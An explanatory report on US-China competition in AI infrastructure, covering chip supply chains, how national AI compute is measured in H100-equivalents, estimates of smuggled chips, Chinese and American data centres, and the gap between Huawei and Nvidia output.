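# US-China competition in AI infrastructure and why governments resist limits on AI

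## What are the two countries competing over, and what would restraint mean?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat staying ahead as a matter of national strength. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and the entrepreneur Elon Musk publicly agreed. President Donald Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

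The United States and China are competing partly over frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A frontier model is a large file of numbers, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it. The machinery used to train and run these models is much harder to copy, and much of the competition is over how much of it each country has. Governments can count this machinery, subsidise it and block its sale.

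### From chipmaking tools to electricity

AI infrastructure means the chips, memory, data centres, networks and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the research group Epoch AI, traces the supply chain back to the Dutch company ASML. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus on silicon. Ultraviolet light carries the pattern of a mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The factory etches away the material that the pattern leaves exposed, then repeats the process for the next layer. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the policy institute IAPS, the whole process takes hundreds of steps, and defects can occur at any of them.

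Most companies that design AI chips do not own the factories that make them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD spend a year or longer designing each new chip, then send the design to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC's plants, most of which are in Taiwan, make nearly all the world's AI chips. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

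In a finished AI chip, the processor sits next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds it data quickly. HBM is the most expensive component in the package. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor.

The two countries are also competing to build data centres. An AI data centre holds thousands of these chips in racks, along with ordinary processors, storage, cooling and power equipment, and the network switches that let the chips work together on one job. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a running microwave oven. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, reports that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips because of the other equipment. So 100,000 such chips need about 200 megawatts. By late 2025, AI data centres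 worldwide had a power capacity in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

How soon a site can get that electricity matters more than its price. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt US data centre. It found that opening a year late would cost the data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled.

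Output along the supply chain grows only as fast as the slowest link allows. Several links consist of one to three companies in the United States or in places friendly to it, so Washington and its partners can withhold what those companies make. They already restrict exports of lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and the processor part of AI chips.

### What compute buys

Compute is the amount of calculation that a stock of AI chips can perform. Developers use it mainly to train models and to run them. To train a model, a developer feeds enormous amounts of text and other data into a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and corrects them after each batch so that the network's predictions improve. Running the trained model, called inference, happens every time someone asks it a question or gives it a task. Training a frontier model occupies a great many chips for weeks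 or months, while inference needs chips for as long as people use the model. The same chips can usually do either job, and older ones often stay in service long after developers have stopped using them to train frontier models.

More compute makes for more capable models because it allows a developer to train a larger network on more data. A common rule of thumb for language models puts the number of calculations in a training run at six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of text fragments in the training data, so doubling both quadruples the calculations. Over many generations of models, developers have found that a model's errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly as compute rises, though each further improvement takes several times as much compute as the last. This is why the compute used to train frontier language models has grown so fast, by a factor of five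 a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 chips and GPT-4, released in 2023, on a reported 25,000 better ones, according to IAPS. It later planned a system of 400,000 chips that were better still. Researchers also use compute for the many smaller experiments that help them design the main training run.

Once a model exists, compute limits how much it can be used. Every answer requires computation, so a fixed stock of chips can serve only a limited number of people at once. The limit is tighter for AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision and may work for hours on one assignment. A country or company with twice the chips can run roughly twice as many agents to write software, do science or look for weaknesses in a rival's computer networks.

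Some of those agents work on AI itself. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay behind the September exchange, says progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its own successors. If that is right, compute produces better models, which help to make still better ones, and a lead could widen by itself. This is probably the most serious reason for a state to care about a one-year lead.

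Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argue that the countries that host the AI build-out will shape who controls AI and what values it carries, and that authoritarian states that pulled ahead would gain tools for repression at home and military dominance abroad. The spending is on the scale of a national effort. They estimate that the biggest US technology companies will spend some $670 billion in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP.

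The link between compute and national power is looser than this suggests. In *The Race to What?*, a commentary on Amodei's essay, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead on, by how much and for how long, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances should count for so little beside them. Epoch AI also estimates, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier AI. A country's total compute is therefore closer to an upper limit on what it could devote to its best models than a measure of what it actually devotes to them.

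### The H100-equivalent

Comparing national totals requires a common unit, because neither chips nor dollars will do. Nvidia's H100, first shipped in 2022, cost six times as much as the company's flagship chip of 2016 and performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar, which makes one H100 worth about a hundred of the older chips. The usual solution is to convert everything into H100s. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips. For a mixed stock the results add up:

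$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \sum_i n_i \times \frac{r_i}{r_{\text{H100}}}$$

Here *n* is the number of chips of a given type and *r* is that type's rated speed. One of Google's TPUv7 chips performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chip counts alone can understate growth in compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them than in the previous quarter, but their total compute doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts that quarter's shipments at roughly 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents.

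The H100-equivalent is based on chips' rated performance and leaves out how fast a chip's memory can supply data and how quickly chips can exchange results. Both matter a great deal when a model is running. Epoch AI has tried to account for them in a separate index. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when compute grew 2.6 times. Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore differ quite a lot in how many agents they can run, and the one with newer chips and better memory could probably run more.

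### Four things people call restraint

When somebody proposes to "slow down AI", the proposal may be any of four different policies, and they do not cost the same.

Unilateral restraint means that one developer or country limits its own AI development whatever the others do. Anthropic offers a mild example: it committed itself to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, without waiting for its competitors. (This limits how the company works more than how fast.)

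In a coordinated slowdown, several developers hold back together, with or without government backing. Amodei proposes one in which frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He expects parts of it to need government support because the law makes some coordination between companies difficult. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the work could begin without an antitrust exemption or new legislation.

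Agreed limits are restrictions that two or more governments accept on condition that the others do too. The nearest thing to an example between Washington and Beijing is a May 2026 plan to "set up a protocol" that would stop non-state groups from obtaining AI models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the plan, and the Council on Foreign Relations reported it in *Trump Wraps China Visit*. A hotline or a regular dialogue would not be an agreed limit, because neither restricts anything.

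Export controls are a restraint that one country imposes on another. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and began requiring licences for five more countries, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The aim was to stop China from using American chips remotely, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

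A country that slows down alone loses ground to everyone else. If all American companies slow down together, they don't lose ground to each other, but they may lose it to Chinese companies. If both governments keep to limits, and each can tell whether the other is complying, the gap between the countries could stay about the same. Export controls are meant to widen the gap without requiring any American developer to slow down. So Trump's worry about giving up an edge applies fully to unilateral restraint, but an argument against one of these four policies may not work against the others.

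A government can also combine safety coordination with export controls. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for coordination with China on safety and for "holding the line on export controls" in the same sentence. Slowing down does not require a halt to AI development, which Amodei considers both infeasible and undesirable. He asks for time between advances to make models safe and have outsiders confirm that they are.

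### How chips and data centres became a concern of state

China's government made AI a national priority five years before the US government imposed broad restrictions on AI chips. The dates below for American chip rules up to 2025 come from Epoch AI.

- 20 July 2017: China's State Council issues its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) calls "an ambitious roadmap", with targets through 2030.
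- October 2022: the United States, having earlier restricted chipmaking equipment and sales to particular companies, places broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- 2023: Washington tightens the chip controls.
- April 2025: Washington extends them to the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold for the Chinese market, and partly loosens the rules later in the year.
- 13 to 15 May 2026: Trump meets Xi Jinping in Beijing, on what Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes is the first visit to China by a US president in nine years.
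- 23 to 25 September 2026: Xi visits Washington, and the two governments agree to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House adds that the leaders will call the technology "super intelligence", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026); researchers usually keep that word for AI far beyond human experts.
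- 16 November 2026: the Commerce Department announces its new rule on chips in data centres abroad.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet for the third time in the year, in Shenzhen, with their dispute over AI chips unresolved, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

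## How much AI computing does each country have, and how is it measured?

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States has received about 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and China about 10 percent, including chips made in China. That makes the American stock about seven times China's. Nobody keeps a public register of where AI chips are, so Epoch AI calculated these shares from customs records and estimates of Chinese production. Their reliability depends on what those records leave out.

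### Following chips through customs

Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data. A chip shipped to Texas or Malaysia therefore appears in Taiwan's trade records, and usually in the destination's as well. Chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies make for their home market don't cross a border, so Epoch AI has to estimate those separately.

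The American share is growing, and 何 reports that it reached 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026. China's share is larger when measured by the number of chips, at about 18 percent of the world's total. If those chips supply 10 percent of the world's compute, the average AI chip in China provides a little over half as much compute as the average chip worldwide.

Counting AI chips involves guesswork, both in estimating sales and in tracking shipments across borders. Most chip companies do not disclose how many AI chips they sell, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data describes estimating Nvidia's and AMD's sales from their revenue. Customs records are also incomplete. The United States reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, and *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, calculates that these imports and domestic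 production together account for only half of the chips the country uses. Customs records count a chip mounted in a server as a server, so anyone tracking AI chips also has to track servers and work out which processors are inside.

### Smuggled chips

If a smuggler sends a chip from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China under a false description, a count based on customs data may place the chip in Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

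Epoch AI estimated how much computing power was diverted to China, using evidence from both the exporting and the receiving side. On the export side, it listed the cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged diversion, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly has tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Courts have not ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But investigators also miss a lot of diversion. Epoch AI assumed that they detect about a quarter of it, allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent, and arrived at a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

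On the import side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of grey-market vendors in China by the number of chips each seems to sell, and got about 700,000 chips. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so vendors look for customers fairly openly and reporters can find them. Epoch AI then combined the two results, which overlap a good deal. That is somewhat reassuring, although some of the same chips probably appear in both.

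Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips make up a third of China's total follows from these figures. The 300,000 H100-equivalents allegedly smuggled equal about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, so the legal and domestic stock was about 1.2 million. Adding the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings the total to about 1.9 million, of which 35 percent is smuggled. At the top of the range, the smuggled share would be more than half.

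Smuggling matters less for the comparison with the United States, because smuggled chips make up only about 3 percent of the world's AI compute by the median estimate. Even if the customs method missed every smuggled chip, adding them would raise China's share from 10 percent to about 13 percent, or to 17 or 18 percent at the top of the range.

Trade records contain an independent sign of smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would produce this mismatch, because smugglers have much more reason to lie to Malaysian customs than to Chinese customs. Differences in record-keeping can also produce a mismatch, for instance when the importing country records where a server was made and the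 exporting country records only its next stop. At the price per unit of compute in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The smuggling estimate may already include some of these chips, since Megaspeed's data centres are also in Malaysia.

### Chips that China uses but does not have

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which American rules have generally allowed. Counting chips by location adds these to the host country's total. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, tried to add up all the computing power that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is.

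| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Rented compute is the largest and least certain item. A second ChinaTalk author instead estimated how much compute Chinese developers would need to train their models and serve their users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk still considers the number reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

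It compared that total with a world stock of about 20 million, which implies that Chinese companies can use about 14 percent of the world's AI compute. Without the compute they rent abroad, the share falls to 9 percent, close to Epoch AI's customs figure. Two fairly different methods thus give similar figures for the compute physically in China, and most of the disagreement about "China's compute" is about whether to count compute rented abroad.

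ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel. One reader disputed this and seems to be right. During training, chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same data centre, so the distance to Beijing hardly matters. The reader thought restrictions on sending Chinese user data abroad were probably the bigger barrier.

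AI compute can also be counted by owner. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is almost the same as the American share by location, but it covers a different set of chips, because these companies own data centres abroad and other companies own chips in the United States. A count by owner also doesn't show who benefits from the compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is involved with Oracle in a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia. A count by location assigns that cluster to Malaysia, though at least part of it would be Chinese in a count by user.

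About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China, according to Reuters reporting that *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relayed in late November. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so this stockpile equals about a third of the AI compute that mainland China had at the end of 2025. UN trade data treats Hong Kong and the mainland as separate customs territories, as AEI notes, so China's share could jump if the stockpile moved to the mainland, even if no new chips left Taiwan.

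### Why official Chinese totals do not compare

Chinese officials give national totals in exaflops. An exaflop is 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations per second. Converting a total into an equivalent number of H100 chips requires knowing how long the numbers in the calculations are, because a chip can process many more short numbers per second than long ones. Short numbers are less precise, but AI developers can use them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre estimates uses the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers, 1,979 trillion operations per second. The same chip performs half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and about 67 trillion on ordinary 32-bit numbers.

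One official total shows how much this matters. A reader of ChinaTalk's estimate pointed to a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops, or 1,590 exaflops, at the end of 2025. In H100s, that could mean:

- about 800,000, if the operations are 8-bit;
- about 1.6 million, if they are 16-bit;
- about 24 million, if they are 32-bit, which is more than the whole world had.

The 16-bit reading gives a believable answer and is probably right. But Chinese targets do not all use the same precision. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the government's goal of 300 exaflops of national computing capacity in 2025 refers to 32-bit operations. The programme behind that goal includes supercomputing centres and ordinary data centres as well as AI facilities. Comparing the 300 exaflops with an American figure in 8-bit operations therefore mixes different kinds of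 work on different kinds of machine.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

A single site is easier to check than a national total because analysts can photograph it from space. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in China. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so they counted the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much power the equipment inside could use. They left out one zone with few cooling towers because it probably holds ordinary servers. To tell whether a building was running, they looked for water vapour above the towers and for the coloured smears that moving fans produce in the images.

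Four buildings at Huawei's Horinger site had enough cooling for AI, with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. One of them had not opened, and about 76 percent of the racks in the area are reportedly in use, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the power in use at 170 megawatts. Cottier and Bye inferred from the buildings' opening dates and Huawei's sales that the site runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, and together the chips provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

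The comparison is with Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The evidence for this site is better because SpaceX's stock market filing states how many Nvidia chips it installed in each phase. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* combines the filing with satellite images.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate applies from | 18 August 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
| AI chips | about 113,000 | about 440,000 |
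| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 |

Horinger has 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2 but 18 percent of its power. The American site gets about two and a half times as much compute from each megawatt:

$$\frac{1{,}112{,}000 \div 946}{81{,}000 \div 170} \approx \frac{1{,}175}{476} \approx 2.5$$

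The difference comes from the chips. Including its share of the other equipment, each chip at Colossus 2 uses about 40 percent more power than one at Horinger but does three and a half times as much work, or about 2.5 times as much per unit of power. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's chip count from its power supply and the chips Huawei was selling, so the 2.5 mostly reflects the rated efficiency of those chips rather than measurements at the site.

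The two estimates start two months apart, but both still applied in early November, when Epoch AI published the comparison. Colossus 2 has since grown to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents on 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. Horinger now has 5.5 percent as much computing, and the ratio of computing per megawatt between the two sites is still 2.5. If Horinger's fourth building opens in late December, as Epoch AI expects, the site will have 104,000 H100-equivalents and be back at 7 percent. The uncertainty in Horinger's estimate is larger than any of these changes, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 to 13 percent of what Colossus 2 had in June.

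China has larger sites than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly ByteDance's, with 123,000 H100-equivalents on 221 megawatts. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. If the report is right and the site has as much computing per megawatt as the other two, it could hold perhaps half a million H100-equivalents. That would be a big step for China but less than half of what Colossus 2 had in June.

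Adding up known sites does not give reliable national totals, because Epoch AI's list covers about 46 percent of the world's AI compute and most of the sites on it are American. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters but treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound, because outsiders can see so little of China's infrastructure. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of fifteen. They mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and arrived at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026.

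That makes the American lead in data centre power only about 2.3 to 1. Multiplying this by the 2.5-fold difference in compute per megawatt gives a compute lead of nearly 6 to 1, close to the 7 to 1 in the customs data. The match is partly luck, since the power figures include data centres that do no AI work. But it suggests that China's weaker chips account for at least as much of the compute gap as its smaller data centre power capacity does.

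### Spending

The largest American technology companies will spend an estimated $670 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking rose from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of GDP by the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In June, Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations. Companies in that position have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep building at the same rate.

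Chinese spending is much harder to add up from company accounts. Everlyn and colleagues point out that the biggest tenant of China's data centres files no annual report with American regulators, and that several of the biggest landlords have never listed their shares. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) gives a projected completion date of 2028 for the draft plan. The whole plan would cost less than half of what the American companies are spending this year alone. CNN (2026) reported a larger plan of $560 billion, but it covers information infrastructure in general. Neither figure is a yearly budget, and private companies spend money as well, so these totals can't give a reliable ratio of Chinese to American spending.

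Chinese AI companies also have less income to spend on computing infrastructure. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why are Chinese models so close behind?

China has a seventh of the compute, but its best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by only about three months. Sebastian Raschka calculated this gap from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Anybody can download an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the file and sells access. In October, Epoch AI had found a larger gap in cybersecurity, with open-weight models six to seven months behind.

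A rough calculation shows how surprising this is. With frontier training compute growing about fivefold a year, suppose Chinese developers train with a seventh as much as their American rivals and nothing else differs. They would then reach any given amount of training compute later by

$$\frac{\ln 7}{\ln 5} \approx 1.2 \text{ years}$$

or about fourteen months. A lag of three months corresponds to a gap in compute of only 1.5 times, and a lag of six and a half months to 2.4 times. Something must make up for the rest.

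Rented compute narrows China's compute gap with the United States but leaves most of the puzzle unexplained. If Chinese companies can use 14 percent of the world's compute rather than 10, the gap shrinks to about five to one and the expected lag to a year.

How developers use their compute is probably more of the answer, since a national total is only an upper limit on what goes into frontier models. China has a few leading developers and can give them a larger share of its smaller stock of chips. For example, the operator of the VNET campus describes it as a site for large language models that handles training work. A country with a seventh of the chips may therefore do much more than a seventh of the training, but it would have fewer chips left to serve users.

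Published methods also help whoever is behind. When a developer describes a better way to train a model, its rivals can use it without repeating the failed experiments that led to it. This shortens the lag in the calculation above, because progress then comes from shared methods as well as from compute. But Chinese developers also release many of their best models for anyone to study, and American developers with more chips can use the same ideas.

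The same objection applies to the claim that scarcity has simply made Chinese developers more efficient. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes growing use of open-weight models that need less compute, and reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and train some. These efficiency gains are real, but once they are public they can only keep the gap from widening. H100-equivalents also understate how many users China's chips can serve. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, counts as only about 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running models because its memory is fast, and China bought about 1.5 million of them. For training, H100-equivalents may overstate China's capacity, because rated speed ignores software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software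 for Chinese chips unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

Developers can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, a practice known as distillation. By asking the rival's model many questions, they can get some of the results of an expensive training run. OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of this in early 2025. Distillation would help to explain why the gap is wider in cybersecurity, where American developers restrict what their models will do and a rival can therefore collect fewer useful answers. But the pattern would look much the same if Chinese developers had merely tuned their models to the best-known general benchmarks, so the difference between the two lags does not show which explanation is right.

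Finally, the three-month gap may not measure the distance between the two countries well. Raschka compared models that the public can use, and developers keep some of their strongest models private. Some open-weight models are also American, and the best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models, twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Rented chips, concentrated training and shared methods could together plausibly cut the fourteen-month gap to six or seven months. Getting to three would probably also take distillation or benchmarks that make the gap look smaller. If so, more compute would still help Chinese developers, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that it would help them a great deal. It calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.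 The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are a fifth as many as in that export scenario.

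## What holds each country's build-out back?

China has more than enough electricity for its AI chips but cannot make enough chips. American companies can buy more chips than anyone else but have trouble finding sites with the power to run them.

### Why Huawei's chips are slower

Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI compute that Chinese chip designers produce. Its best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* finds that Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 at 4-bit operations. Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, because Nvidia will be selling newer chips by then. Huawei's first chip to come near Nvidia's B200, which was released in late 2024, will be the Ascend 970, due in late 2028.

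Much of the difference comes from Huawei's manufacturer, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). A chip can do more calculations if it has more transistors, and a designer can add transistors by packing them more densely, making each piece of silicon (a die) larger, or putting more dies in one package. SMIC cannot match TSMC on density because export controls keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. It prints with deep ultraviolet light instead, which has a longer wavelength and cannot draw such fine lines in one exposure. SMIC gets finer lines by splitting a pattern over several masks and exposing the wafer once for each, which is slow and leaves more room for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's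 density to stay about twice SMIC's through 2030.

Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of working dies, or yield, shrinks exponentially with area:

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

Here *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the die's area. In Epoch AI's example, a 137-square-millimetre phone chip has a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

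The formula probably explains why Huawei's Ascend 950 has weaker specifications than the 910C, the chip it replaces. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which TSMC reportedly made. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and its two dies are about 400 square millimetres each. At the defect density in the example, 18 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with 35 percent of the smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce over three times as many good dies. SMIC does not publish its defect rate, but in 2025 Epoch AI cited reports that its yields were below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

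SMIC also has too few production lines. An issue brief from ICLE, a law and economics research centre, cites the analyst Gregory Allen, who put SMIC's 7-nanometre output in the "low tens of thousands" of wafers a month. The original plan was for hundreds of thousands.

The remaining option is packaging, in which Chinese companies have decades of experience. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, a fourfold gain by 2028, but SMIC's process will become only about 20 percent denser. Most of the gain must therefore come from larger dies or more dies per package. From 2030 Huawei also intends to stack one layer of logic on another in its AI chips, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is practising on phone chips, which are small and produce little heat. Both layers of a stack have to work, so at a 12 percent yield per layer, only about 1 percent of two-layer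 stacks would work. Nvidia plans to stack logic two years before Huawei does, using denser layers from TSMC.

### The memory shortage

For now, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output more than its processors do. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls on them took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its share in 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devoted only 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and that it will devote 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

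Huawei has designed chips to work around the shortage. When a model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one fragment at a time, and the chip must read the model's parameters from memory again for each fragment. Huawei sells one version of the Ascend 950 for each stage. The 950PR processes prompts with cheaper, slower memory, and the 950DT writes answers with memory two and a half times as fast.

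| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

The chip counts are Epoch AI's median estimates, and the last column multiplies them by the chips' rated speeds, about half an H100 for both versions of the 950 and 0.76 for the 910C. The total is close to Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000. The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch AI inferred them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls them highly speculative. The main point, that fewer than one in six of Huawei's chips this year will use HBM made in China, doesn't depend on them.

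### Huawei's output next to Nvidia's

Nvidia will sell an estimated 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, worth about 23 million H100-equivalents. It therefore sells 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei makes, and the average Nvidia chip has 6.6 times the rated speed:

$$\frac{5.9}{1.5} \times \frac{23 \div 5.9}{0.88 \div 1.5} \approx 3.9 \times 6.6 \approx 26$$

Huawei produces about 3.8 percent as much compute as Nvidia, and at most 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Colossus 2, the data centre in Memphis, already holds as much compute as Huawei would make in twenty months at this year's rate. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong equal two-thirds of Huawei's output for a year.

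Both countries have AI chip designers besides Huawei and Nvidia. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that Cambricon, another Chinese designer, shipped 142,000 AI chips in 2025, and several smaller companies add to that. Including the other designers on both sides would hardly improve China's relative position, though, because Broadcom, a US company, shipped more than twice as much compute in the third quarter alone as Huawei will make all year.

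Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents and Huawei about 1 million, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 4 percent for 2026, because the 2028 projection assumes Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, while most of its 2026 output depends on foreign HBM or slower memory. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei's output rises from about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1 percent in 2028.

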